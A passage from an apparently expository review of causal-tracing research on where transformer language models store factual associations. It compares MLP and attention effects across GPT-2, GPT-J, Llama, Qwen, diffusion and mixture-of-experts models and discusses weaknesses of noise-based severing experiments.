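MEMIT also uses this range to edit the model. It first finds a vector that would make the model give the new answer if the vector replaced the subject's state after the last layer in the range, which is layer 8 in GPT-J. It then adjusts the MLP modules in the range one layer at a time so that each contributes a roughly equal part of the change. This matches the researchers' interpretation of the severed trace, in which the MLP modules have largely finished supplying the fact by that layer.

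They say they chose the range of layers where the gap is largest, but in the three-layer example this rule would select layer 1, whose MLP module contributes nothing. If the gap in GPT-J starts to shrink only after layer 8, the modules just above layer 8 still matter. The trace therefore supports choosing a range of lower layers but doesn't determine where that range starts and ends.

Editing tests also leave the boundaries uncertain. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues compared edits to five sets of MLP layers, four in the region of strong effects and one in late layers. Sets with more layers worked better, and the late set was considerably worse. Edits to attention modules also worked considerably worse than edits to MLP modules. Because the only set outside the region was late in the model, the comparison can't show whether moving the range up by a few layers would have helped.

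### Corrupted outputs are not neutral

A severed run adds corrupted vectors to a clean state. Besides leaving out information about the city, these vectors could push the state towards a different subject or interfere with later computation that uses it. Zhang and Nanda suggested similar interference as a reason why restoring several layers together works better than restoring each alone.

The interference would be greatest for low layers, because more severed modules follow them. In GPT-2 XL, a state restored after layer 5 receives 42 corrupted MLP outputs by the end of the model, while one restored after layer 40 receives only seven. A crossover could therefore appear even if the MLP modules performed no lookup.

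In the three-layer example, suppose that layer 1 already produces the city and the later MLP modules add nothing useful, but each corrupted MLP output lowers the probability of "Seattle" by 0.3. With MLPs severed, the effects would again be 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the ordinary effects would still be 0.6 at every layer. The severed trace can't distinguish this model from the one in which MLP modules supply the city.

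An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by severing the MLP modules in blocks. After restoring a state at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL, they would sever only the modules in layers 13 to 22 in one run and only those in layers 23 to 32 in another. If the middle modules retrieve the fact, the first cut should lower the effect far more than the second. If the problem is mainly interference, both cuts should lower it.

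Another check is to hold the severed modules at different values, such as their average outputs over many prompts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that the choice of replacement value changes which components an experiment identifies as important. A crossover that appears with several replacement values would be more convincing than one that appears only with noised outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also recommends control experiments that patch unrelated states.

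Combining clean and corrupted values that never occur together may also make the model behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites research that found patching experiments often produce such unnatural states, though these are not always harmful. It also cites a finding that patching estimates include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. This is a particular concern with the usual noise, which roughly triples an embedding's length.

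### Why severing attention may change little

Severing attention left the curve for GPT-J almost unchanged, and Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that attention at the last subject token isn't an important part of factual recall. But the experiment is a weak test of attention's role, because "Space" and "Need" stay noised. The restored state can change how much weight attention gives to each token, and "le" can attend to its own clean state, but attention can't get clean information about the name from the other subject tokens even when it isn't severed.

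This may explain an apparent conflict in the GPT-J results. When the researchers restored attention outputs in ten-layer windows, they found strong effects in the earliest layers at the last subject token, where they think attention recognises the name and joins its pieces. The restored outputs come from the clean run, in which "Space" and "Need" had no added noise. In the severed trace those tokens are noisy, so the joining fails with or without severing. The lack of change when attention is severed is therefore compatible with attention being essential for assembling the subject before the MLP modules use it.

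A fairer test would restore the low-layer states of all the subject tokens, so that attention at the last subject token could gather information from the uncorrupted name. Severing attention there would then show how much the answer depends on that step.

Severing attention sometimes changes the trace. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) reports that it made a marked difference in layers 10 to 20 at the last corrupted token, while severing MLP modules mattered in early and middle layers. The study looks at relations, and if the noise covers the relation's words and leaves the subject clean, attention can still carry useful information from the subject, which would explain why severing it matters here. The paper concludes that attention modules in these layers help store relations, but the result shows only that the restored state acts through those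 modules, which might just copy information from the subject.

### What the rest of the model can do instead

The tokens after the subject can still attend to "le" and process the information from it with their own MLP modules. The word "downtown" could therefore, in principle, have received the clean name and retrieved the city itself, but the low-layer states lost their effect anyway. This strengthens the evidence that those states depend on the MLP modules at "le".

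The conclusion is weaker for states in higher layers, because the MLP modules at the last token of the prompt, "downtown", are not severed and may still have to derive the city from what the state contains. Severing those modules as well would help to test this.

Modules can also change their contributions when others are disabled, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), disabling attention layers in a language model often led a later attention layer to increase its influence on the answer and make up for part of the loss, while other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP modules had less influence than before, which could also offset the loss if they normally suppress the answer. Self-repair occurred even in networks trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage it.

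Self-repair may also involve many small changes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how neurons in the final MLP layer responded when researchers disabled an attention head. In one example, the 1,000 neurons that changed most accounted for only about half of the total change. Severing a few suspected backup neurons could therefore leave much of the compensation in place.

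Compensation of this kind would make a gap smaller, so it is unlikely to have created the loss of effect in GPT-2 XL's low layers. It is a greater problem for the attention results, where MLP modules could have made up for the severed outputs. The self-repair experiments disable components in otherwise ordinary runs, so they don't measure how much compensation occurs in a severed trace. An experimenter could measure this by saving the outputs of all the unsevered modules in the ordinary restored run, inserting them into the severed run, and seeing how much further the effect falls.

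## Do other transformer language models show the same pattern?

Meng and colleagues repeated their trace on four other GPT models: GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters), GPT-2 Large (774 million), GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In all four, MLP modules at the last subject token had strong effects, as in GPT-2 XL, though the layer where the effect peaked differed between models. Researchers have since run causal tracing on Llama, Qwen, Gemma and other model families. Most also find an early MLP site, but they disagree about how much attention contributes there, especially in Qwen.

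### More early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

For GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, Meng and colleagues reused the GPT-2 XL prompts and dropped those that the larger model completed with a different word. The traces therefore cover only facts that GPT-2 XL also completes correctly, and facts that only a larger model completes correctly might produce different traces.

The early MLP site appears in both GPT-2 and GPT-J, even though their layers are built differently. In GPT-2, the MLP module takes as input the token's state after the same layer's attention module has added to it. In GPT-J, the two modules run in parallel on the state from the previous layer.

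Restoring attention outputs in the first layers at the last subject token has a more visible effect in the two larger models than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may play a larger part in storing facts in these models, or that a model with fewer layers has to process the subject's name in just one or two of them, which would concentrate the effect. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so the second explanation fits GPT-J, which has 28, better than GPT-NeoX, which has 44.

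Restoring states at subject tokens before the last one lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-NeoX but had little effect in GPT-2 XL. This may be because a name with a clean beginning and a noised end points a capable model towards a different subject, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Seventeen models, with a different result for Qwen

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they used 100 CounterFact sentences that it completed correctly and added noise at three times the standard deviation of the subject embeddings. They measured the average indirect effect as a change in probability, focusing on the last subject token.

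Many of the 17 models are related. Five are GPT models, three are Llama models and five are Qwen2.5 models. DeepSeek made the other four by further training three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model to imitate its own R1 model. Eight of the 17 therefore descend from Qwen2.5, and none has DeepSeek's own architecture.

In the GPT and Llama models, the early effects at the last subject token came mainly from MLP modules. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the distilled DeepSeek model built on it, early attention modules had notably high effects. The distilled models generally resembled the models they started from, so distillation did not create the difference between the Qwen-based models and the others.

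The full set of traces is less clear-cut than this contrast. Choe and colleagues report that attention and MLP modules both contribute in the early layers across the Qwen family. GPT-2 Large also shows early attention effects, although its family supposedly relies on MLP modules. GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Llama-3.2-3B (only 12, 24 and 28 layers) show no clear attention effect at the last subject token. This counts against the idea that early attention stands out simply because a model is shallow.

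### Severing attention has little effect

Choe and colleagues then severed each module by returning its output to the corrupted value after restoring a clean state. They chose the layers to sever with the help of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. With *x* for a layer's share of the effect and *L* for the number of layers, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2L \sum_i x_i}$$

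The coefficient is 0 if all layers have the same effect and close to 1 if a single layer has the whole effect. In the Qwen model and its distilled relative, the attention effect was highly concentrated in the fourth layer. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the effects of both modules were spread more evenly across layers. A module can have a high coefficient even if its effect is weak, because a weak effect can also be concentrated in one layer.

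Severing the most concentrated layers lowered the average indirect effect by these amounts:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 0% | 84% |

On this test, Qwen looks much like Llama. Attention matters most in GPT-2 XL, the model in which the MLP site first appeared.

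Choe and colleagues regard the result for Qwen as a failure of the method. They think information can bypass a blocked attention module by other routes, but not a blocked MLP module, because an MLP module works on one token alone. They therefore looked for an intervention that would suppress attention more fully.

The two results may not conflict because, as in GPT-J, the rest of the name stays noised in a severed trace, so severing attention removes little clean information. If early attention in Qwen combines the parts of the name for the MLP modules to use, we would expect restoring it to have a strong effect and severing it to have a weak one.

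### Does zeroing the modules settle the question?

To resolve the discrepancy, Choe and colleagues used a test without noise, adapted from a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues. They set either the MLP or the attention outputs to zero at the last subject token, in five consecutive layers at a time. Factual recall was substantially impaired when they zeroed early MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, and when they zeroed early attention outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B and its distilled relative. They conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention.

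Their measure of damage, the objects rate, counts how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens are close in meaning to any word collected from Wikipedia passages related to the subject. They used a separate language model to judge similarity. The objects rate doesn't measure whether the model still gives the right answer, since for the Space Needle, a word such as "tower" could count as much as "Seattle". The cut-off for similarity is also somewhat arbitrary. "Combat" and "fight" pass at 0.71, while "movie" and "cinema" fail at 0.68.

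This score falls whenever the model can no longer identify the sentence's subject. If the attention outputs at "le" are set to zero in the first five layers, "le" receives no information from "Space" and "Need" in those layers and remains a common word ending. The model would then produce fewer words about the tower even if MLP modules held every fact about it. Zeroing can show that Qwen needs early attention, but not that it retrieves the fact there.

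Model family also doesn't fully predict the results. Llama-3.2-3B loses most when its early attention is zeroed, although its restoration trace points to MLP modules. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen depends on both early attention and MLP modules. Choe and colleagues call the results for the 7-billion-parameter version inconsistent.

So zeroing doesn't settle the question. A more direct test would restore the early attention outputs at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. If the model still recovered the right answer, attention would be supplying more than the name; if it didn't, the MLP modules at that token would be supplying the rest.

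### Subjects of a single token

If early attention only joins the tokens of a name, it should matter less for single-token names. Choe and colleagues built 100 sentences with single-token subjects and rephrased the prompts so that all the models gave the same predictions. The early attention effect in Qwen persisted, which is the best evidence in the paper that Qwen differs from the other models.

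This result rules out joining as the whole explanation, but doesn't show that attention retrieves the fact. A token can attend to itself, so the clean attention output at a one-token subject may contain a copy of the subject's embedding. Restoring that output would give later MLP modules information that identifies the subject, even though the embedding itself is noised.

Across the models in the same test, the effect at the token immediately after the subject was larger when the subject was a single token. Choe and colleagues suggest that one token gives the model too little room to gather information about the subject, so part of this processing happens at the next token. For short names, the last subject token may therefore be less dominant than the usual averages indicate.

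They also looked for a feature of Qwen's architecture that could explain its behaviour and found none. MLP width doesn't separate Qwen from Llama, since Llama-3.1-8B has wider MLP modules than Qwen2.5-14B but Llama-3.2-1B has narrower ones than Qwen2.5-1.5B. The number of attention heads doesn't separate them either, and both families use the same type of attention. Comparing so few families could hardly identify a cause, because all the Qwen models share a training history as well as a design.

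### Qwen again, and models that fill in masks

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traces Qwen2.5-7B and reaches a different conclusion. It finds an early MLP site in two ordinary language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in two diffusion models of similar size, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Early attention also contributes in Qwen and Dream, but only as a secondary effect.

A diffusion model of this kind starts with masks in place of the answer and fills them in over several steps. For the trace, the researchers appended eight masks to the prompt, ran the model once and measured the probability of the right answer at the first mask. They added noise to the subject as in a left-to-right model.

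In GPT-2 XL, the last subject token is the first that can attend to the whole name. In "Space Needle", for example, "Space" can't attend to "Needle". In a diffusion model, every token can attend to every other, so the model could in principle combine the name's tokens at the first one just as well. The early site still appears at the last one, which suggests that left-to-right attention isn't the only reason for its position.

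LLaDA is the best evidence that diffusion language models show the same pattern, because its developers trained it from scratch. Dream started from Qwen's weights and may have inherited the location of the effect from Qwen. The study also traced five other models. In the smallest diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, which started from GPT-2 Medium, the effect peaked at the first subject token instead.

The diffusion models' peaks were also much lower. For the facts each model gave with most confidence, restoring the best early state or output recovered 86% of the lost probability in Llama and 77% in Qwen, but only 31% in LLaDA and 53% in Dream. When the researchers compared facts with similar clean probabilities, LLaDA's peak was still only 18% to 57% of Llama's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of Qwen's. The researchers conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and tokens.

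A second study of LLaDA, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), fits this conclusion. It hides information with masks instead of noise, then restores the subject tokens over whole blocks of layers. Restoring MLP outputs in layers 0 to 8 gave an indirect effect of 0.917, compared with 0.207 for layers 18 to 25. The paper reports the same pattern in Dream. Since this trace uses no noise, distorted embeddings can't explain the early MLP effect in LLaDA.

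The high value is weaker evidence for retrieval in those layers, because nine layers of clean MLP outputs at the subject tokens can identify the subject for the model, and later layers could then retrieve the fact. Restoring the subject tokens together also does not show which of them matters most.

### Why might the results for Qwen differ?

The two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. Both teams traced a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and report early effects from MLP modules and from attention, but they differ over which comes first.

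| | Choe and colleagues | *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models | Five, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with the 1.5-billion model in the main analysis | One instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters |
| Noise | Three standard deviations of subject embeddings | The same |
| Layers restored together | Not stated | Ten |
| Facts | 100 from CounterFact | The correctly answered ones from a separate pool of 1,209 |
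| Measure | Gain in probability | Share of the lost probability, calculated for each fact |
| Main finding | Early attention contributes more than MLP modules | Early MLP modules contribute more than attention |

The window is the most likely cause of a reversed order. Suppose early attention in Qwen adds 4 percentage points, all in one layer, while ten MLP layers add 0.8 points each.

| Invented example | One layer restored | Ten layers restored |
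|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4 | 4 |
| MLP | 0.8 | 8 |

Attention has five times the effect of the MLP modules when one layer is restored at a time, but half their effect when ten are restored together. Qwen seems to fit this pattern, since its attention effect is concentrated around one layer. Choe and colleagues describe restoring a module at a specific layer, but they adapted the code of Meng and colleagues, which restores ten. If they kept that setting, the two studies used the same window, and window size can't explain why their results differ. A peak plotted at the fourth layer would then represent a window covering most or all of the first ten layers, so it wouldn't show that the fourth layer itself matters.

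The choice of facts could also affect the results. If the effect varied between facts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over 100 facts would have a standard error of 2 points, which is larger than the 1.6-point attention effect at the early site of GPT-2 XL. The larger study includes 676 facts for Qwen in its comparison by confidence alone, so its averages should depend less on which facts were chosen.

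Normalising is less likely to reverse the order of the attention and MLP effects, because it divides both effects on a given fact by the same number. The order can change only if attention matters more for facts with a large total effect than for facts with a small one.

Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Choe and colleagues also report that early attention plays a central role in most of their larger Qwen models. Instruction tuning could contribute to the difference, but results from the distilled models suggest that further training leaves the pattern largely unchanged.

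The MLP ranking for Qwen depends on the noise trace alone. The masked-diffusion study also confirmed its traces with gradients and by disabling MLP modules, but only in LLaDA and Dream. Tracing one Qwen model on one set of facts, first with a one-layer window and then with a ten-layer window, would show whether window size accounts for the disagreement.

Meanwhile, another study gives reason to doubt that early attention is peculiar to Qwen. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, examined Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B with 100 correctly answered questions per model. They added noise to the words that name the subject but estimated each module's effect from gradients instead of restoring its output. For one token and module, the estimate is

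$$\left|\sum_d G_d\left(H_d^{\text{clean}} - H_d^{\text{corrupted}}\right)\right|$$

Here *H* is the module's output, *d* indexes its components, and *G* measures how quickly the difference between the clean and corrupted predictions changes as that output changes. This method scores every module after only a few runs and scores each layer separately, so no window of layers inflates the MLP modules' scores.

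In all five models, Venhoff and colleagues found effects from both MLP and attention modules in early layers at the subject tokens, and a second site in later layers at the last token. Early attention therefore has an effect in Llama and Gemma too. However, the scores are reliable only if effects change linearly between the noised and clean values, which is doubtful under strong noise. They also combine all the subject's tokens and don't distinguish modules that help the answer from those that harm it.

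### Mixture-of-experts models

Lu and colleagues traced whole layers of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Mixtral-8x7B. They used half of each model's 256 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and the other half to test those choices. They also tried several noise scales on one expert in the Qwen model.

In Qwen3, restoring the combined output of the experts in layer 44, near the end of the model, raised the difference between the true and false answers' logits by 0.90, more than restoring any other layer did. A single expert accounted for roughly half of this gain. The gain disappeared when that expert's contribution was taken from a different fact, so the contribution was specific to the fact. However, it never made the true answer the model's top prediction.

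Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Restoring the experts' output in layer 19 of 32 gave a gain of 0.46, but neighbouring layers did about as well, and the chosen expert helped less than the other active one. The pair the model used in the clean run outperformed other pairs, however. A successful trace of a whole layer therefore doesn't show that one expert in it holds the fact.

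Like the comparison of noise scales, these results don't test the early site, because Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt. They would have had to restore the experts' outputs at "le" to test whether these models also have the early MLP site.

Such a trace would raise a problem that ordinary MLP modules don't have, because noise can change which experts the model selects. Even at the last token of the prompt, this happened for 70 of the 128 Mixtral facts in the test half. It would probably happen more often at the subject tokens, where the noise enters directly. Restoring a layer's clean output would then undo both the change in which experts were selected and the change in what they computed.

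### Other families and larger models

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, traced facts about capital cities in English, German, Dutch and French. In their example, Aya-23-35B, a 35-billion-parameter model trained on 23 languages, the effects appeared in similar layers in all four languages. This suggests that the model doesn't keep a separate copy of each fact in a different part of the network for each language.

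Schut and colleagues had to adjust the noise for this experiment because a model may be more confident in some languages than in others, and a confident answer can take stronger noise to suppress. They checked that the answer's probability fell below a set threshold for every noised prompt. They also needed rules for matching tokens, since the same name can have different numbers of tokens in two languages. Their facts all concern a single relation, so the result may not hold for other kinds of knowledge.

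*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also finds an early MLP site at the last subject token in Llama-2-7B. *PRISM Edit* (2026) takes that site as established for ordinary facts and extends tracing to 500 date-dependent facts in Llama-3-8B, to separate the contribution of the subject from that of the time. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) finds that the first of two MLP layers in a toy model has the larger effect, though a two-layer model provides little evidence about middle layers.

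Evidence for some open model families is thin. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) applied noise traces to OLMo and Qwen models with 64 layers, but it studied how an analyst's presentation affects a model's numerical estimate, not factual recall. None of the studies in the table below includes Pythia, which researchers often use to compare models of different sizes.

| Study | Models | Corruption | Layers restored together | Facts | Measure | Finding |
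|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX | Noise | Ten | Up to 1,000 for the two larger models | Probability | Early MLP site in all four, with more early attention in the larger two |
| Choe and colleagues | 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and distilled models | Noise, three standard deviations | Not stated | 100 per model | Probability | Early MLP effects in most GPT and Llama models, early attention as well in Qwen |
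| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B | Noise, three standard deviations | Ten | Correct answers from a pool of 1,209 | Share of lost probability | Early MLP site in all four, with secondary attention in Qwen and Dream |
| *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* | LLaDA-8B | Masks | Nine early or eight late | 550 | Indirect effect | Strong early MLP effect across the subject tokens |
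| Venhoff and colleagues | Three Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B | Noise, adjusted for each model | None restored; gradient estimate for each layer | 100 per model | Difference between predicted distributions | Early MLP and attention effects at the subject tokens |
| Schut and colleagues | Aya-23-35B | Noise, until the probability falls below a threshold | Not stated | Capital cities in four languages | Average indirect effect | Similar layers in every language |
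| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Mixtral-8x7B | Noise, three standard deviations | One, at the last token of the prompt | 256 per model | Logit difference | Effects in layers 44 and 19; early site not tested |

Aya-23-35B is the largest of these models in which facts have been traced from subject to answer. Mixtral-8x7B has more parameters in total, but Lu and colleagues traced only its last token. Larger models may also have been traced, because Schut and colleagues refer to traces of other models, and their paper studies Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, is still the largest model in the table for the more specific claim that MLP modules dominate at an early site. Tracing requires access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers can't check whether the pattern holds in models whose developers keep the weights private.

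## Does every fact and prompt leave the same trace?

Individual prompts can differ sharply from the average. In GPT-2 XL, the average effect at layer 15 is 8.7 percentage points, which would result if every prompt gained 8.7 points or if three in ten gained 29 points and the others gained nothing. The confidence intervals that Meng and colleagues plot can't distinguish the two cases, because they show how precisely the researchers measured the mean. In the second case, the 95% interval for 1,000 prompts would extend less than a point either side of the mean, even though no prompt gained close to 8.7 points.

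### Names whose first word is decisive

In their appendix, Meng and colleagues contrast two prompts about Microsoft products. For "NTFS", a file system, the trace has the usual form, with decisive MLP outputs at the last letter of the name. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", and some of the information seems to pass through attention at "Media". Recall of Mitsubishi Electric's location also depends on the first word, "Mitsubishi", and recall of where Madame de Montesson died seems to depend mainly on "Madame".

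In these three prompts, the first word narrows down the answer. Windows is a Microsoft brand, many Mitsubishi companies have their headquarters in Tokyo, and "Madame" suggests France. No single letter of "NTFS" points to its developer, and "Space" alone doesn't point to the answer for "Space Needle". The early site may therefore appear wherever the model first has enough of the name to narrow down the answer, which for most names is the last token. An experimenter could test this with an invented "Madame de" name. If the model gave the same place of death, it would be relying on the title rather than on anything it had learned about Madame de Montesson.

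Some prompts have no decisive subject token. In one low-confidence trace, the model's prediction that a musician played the piano seemed to come from the word "performing", which isn't part of the musician's name. In another prompt, restoring the clean state at the last subject token made the right answer less likely. Meng and colleagues present these as representative exceptions but don't count how many of the 1,000 prompts are like them.

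### Do the exceptions undermine the average?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, argue that the separate roles of early MLP modules and late attention are less stable than Meng and colleagues supposed. They repeated the traces in GPT-2 XL with the original settings, then applied them to grammar, using sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature. In "Tracy praises those lucky guys", for example, "those" requires a plural noun.

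On average, the early and late sites were no longer discernible when the model had to match a noun to its determiner. They were also less distinct when it had to match a verb to its subject. In the verb-subject case, the MLP effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35, after the attention effect at around layer 25, whereas in factual traces the main MLP effect comes before the attention effect.

Niu and colleagues say that many factual traces also lack the two-site pattern, so they don't conclude that the pattern separates facts from grammar. Their example is one of the original traces by Meng and colleagues, in which MLP modules have an effect at both sites. A single prompt shows that exceptions exist, but not that they are common. When they averaged over factual prompts, the separation between MLP modules and attention reappeared, along with a weaker MLP effect at the late site. Niu and colleagues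 take that weaker effect as a sign that their example is not a negligible anomaly.

This may be right, but the original claim was about averages and still holds. Meng and colleagues found that MLP modules dominate the early site and that attention is important at the late one, which is consistent with a weak late MLP effect. The objection is valid against treating the average map as a description of what happens in each prompt.

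The grammar results are weaker evidence against the localized factual association hypothesis. If middle-layer MLP modules retrieve facts about a named subject, their effect should fade when the prediction depends only on whether a word is plural. An equally strong early site in the grammar prompts would have been a more serious problem for the hypothesis. The two sites also have less room to separate in these sentences. In the determiner example, only "lucky" comes between the noised "those" and the noun the model has to predict.

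### Exact recall, heuristics and guesses

A correct answer doesn't show how the model produced it. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that gives Sweden as Astrid Lindgren's birthplace. The model may have memorised this fact, or it may have inferred it from her Swedish-sounding name.

The researchers built separate sets of prompts, called PRISM, for four kinds of completion in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. PRISM is unrelated to the editing method *PRISM Edit*. A confident answer had to be among the model's three most likely tokens for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. The researchers used the popularity of a fact's subject, measured in Wikipedia page views, to estimate whether the model had memorised the fact. They then traced 1,000 prompts of each kind and normalised the effects.

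| Kind of completion | How the researchers selected prompts | Average trace in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences whose next word is unlikely to be a fact | Strong late effects at the last token of the prompt, no important MLP effect at the last subject token |
| Guess | An answer of the right type that changes between paraphrases | Strong late effects at the last token of the prompt |
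| Heuristic | A confident answer about an invented name, with a detectable cue such as the form of the name | No decisive token, though the last subject token matters more than in ordinary text |
| Exact recall | A confident, correct answer about a well-known subject, with no such cue detected | Clear peak in middle-layer MLP modules at the last subject token, smaller late peak |

Only the prompts for exact recall clearly reproduced the early MLP site. The Llama 2 results supported the same conclusions. This pattern is good evidence for the original hypothesis, since the site is clearest where the model is most likely to have memorised the fact.

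Saynova and colleagues also traced a mixture of 330 recall prompts, 340 heuristic prompts and 330 guesses. The average again showed the familiar MLP peak, although 67% of the prompts weren't exact recall. For example, if recall prompts recovered 30% of the lost probability at the early site and the others only 3%, the mixture would recover about 12%. The peak would be lower but in the same place, and the average wouldn't show that two thirds of the prompts barely contributed to it.

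The original prompts may have been such a mixture. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They found 510 that the model could probably complete with a heuristic, and 365 whose subjects are so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact. They attribute the original conclusion to these 1,209 prompts, but Meng and colleagues report a random sample of 1,000, so the shares in the original study may differ somewhat. Saynova and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the original result came from a mixture.

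### How secure is the separation?

The four sets differ in more than how the model reaches its answer. All the heuristic prompts use invented names, so their flat trace may partly reflect how the model handles unfamiliar names. The model's confidence also differs between the sets. Saynova and colleagues report that their results change depending on whether they take high-probability or low-probability predictions from each set, so some of the contrast between recall and guessing could come from confidence alone.

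The recall set also repeats facts in different wordings. For GPT-2 XL, its 1,322 prompts cover only 191 facts, an average of about seven wordings per fact. A confidence interval computed as if 1,000 of these prompts were independent would be too narrow.

The average can be flat even when the individual traces are not. If the first token of the name recovered 60% of the lost probability in half the prompts and a later token did so in the other half, the average would show 30% at both. Each prompt would still have a decisive token, as the Montesson prompt did with "Madame".

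Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify which of four kinds of completion a prompt produced, based on the prompt's tracing effects at three tokens. The network was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL and up to 78% for the Llama 2 models, compared with 25% by chance, so individual traces differ systematically between the four kinds. However, the network may have detected low confidence or invented names rather than different ways of reaching an answer.

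### A correct guess counts as recall

Tracing studies usually keep only the prompts that a model completes correctly, but some of those completions can be lucky guesses. Suppose a model recalls 20 of 100 facts and guesses the other 80, with a one in four chance of being right each time. On average, it will answer 40 correctly, and half of those answers will be guesses.

How a guess affects the average depends on what the model based it on. In the invented examples below, the first prompt requires recall, the second allows a guess from the subject's name, and the third allows a guess from the rest of the sentence. In all three, the restored state is at the early site.

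| Invented example | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Total effect | Indirect effect | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 55% |
| Guess from the name | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 40% |
| Guess from the sentence | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 50% |

When the model guesses the answer from the rest of the sentence, noise on the subject hardly affects the guess. Such a prompt adds almost nothing to the plain average, so including it lowers the peak without moving it. A guess from the subject's name is more misleading, because noise removes the cue and restoring a subject token brings it back. The trace can then look like recall even if the model knows nothing about that particular person or thing.

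The recall prompt accounts for 73% of the total indirect effect in the table, but neither the plain nor the normalised average shows how many prompts required recall.

### Commonsense statements and the choice of noised word

Lucky answers are especially common when there are only two options. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL could judge statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" as true or false. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL was right about 51% of the time on one dataset, and the traces of its correct answers showed no clear pattern. After fine-tuning, it scored about 77% and its traces were distinct and localised. Gupta and colleagues conclude that tracing can't reveal much about a model's handling of a task unless the model performs the task well.

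Even at 77% accuracy, many correct answers may be luck. If the model either had the fact stored or chose at random, 77% accuracy would mean it had 54% of the facts stored and chose at random for the rest. About 30% of its correct answers would then be lucky.

Whether a statement is plausible depends on all its parts, so Gupta and colleagues added noise to the subject, the verb and the object in separate experiments. Each time, they found strong effects in fairly early layers at the last token of the noised word. The layers with the largest average effects there were:

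| Noised word | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 8 | 5 |
| Verb | 4 | 5 |
| Object | 12 | 12 |

Severing the MLP modules lowered the effect in these early layers, as it does for encyclopedic facts. The peaks in GPT-2 XL are earlier than the layer 15 peak for factual prompts, but fine-tuning changed the model's weights, so the difference may not be due to the kind of knowledge.

The early site moved when different words were noised, which matters for factual traces. The standard experiment leaves verbs and relations clean, so it may miss similar sites at those words. Noising the verb is the closest equivalent here to noising the relation in a factual prompt.

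### Facts that change with time

Noising a word doesn't always create an early site there. *PRISM Edit* (2026) compares noise on the subject with noise on the date in 500 prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly, on facts such as who was president of the United States in 2023.

When the subject was noised, restoring the MLP at the last subject token had its largest effect at layer 4, where it raised the answer's probability by 54.9 percentage points. When the date was noised, the early effect at the date's last token was weak, but restoring attention at the prompt's last token had a strong effect in layers 10 to 15 (35.6 points at layer 10). Attention in these layers brought information about the date to the prompt's last token several layers before attention at layer 16 brought information about the subject.

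The researchers propose that the model first retrieves a description of the subject that doesn't depend on the date, then uses the date to select the right answer. In support, they compared the last subject token's state between prompts with an old date and prompts with a new one, and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 in layers 4 to 8. However, even a small difference between the states can carry information that later modules use.

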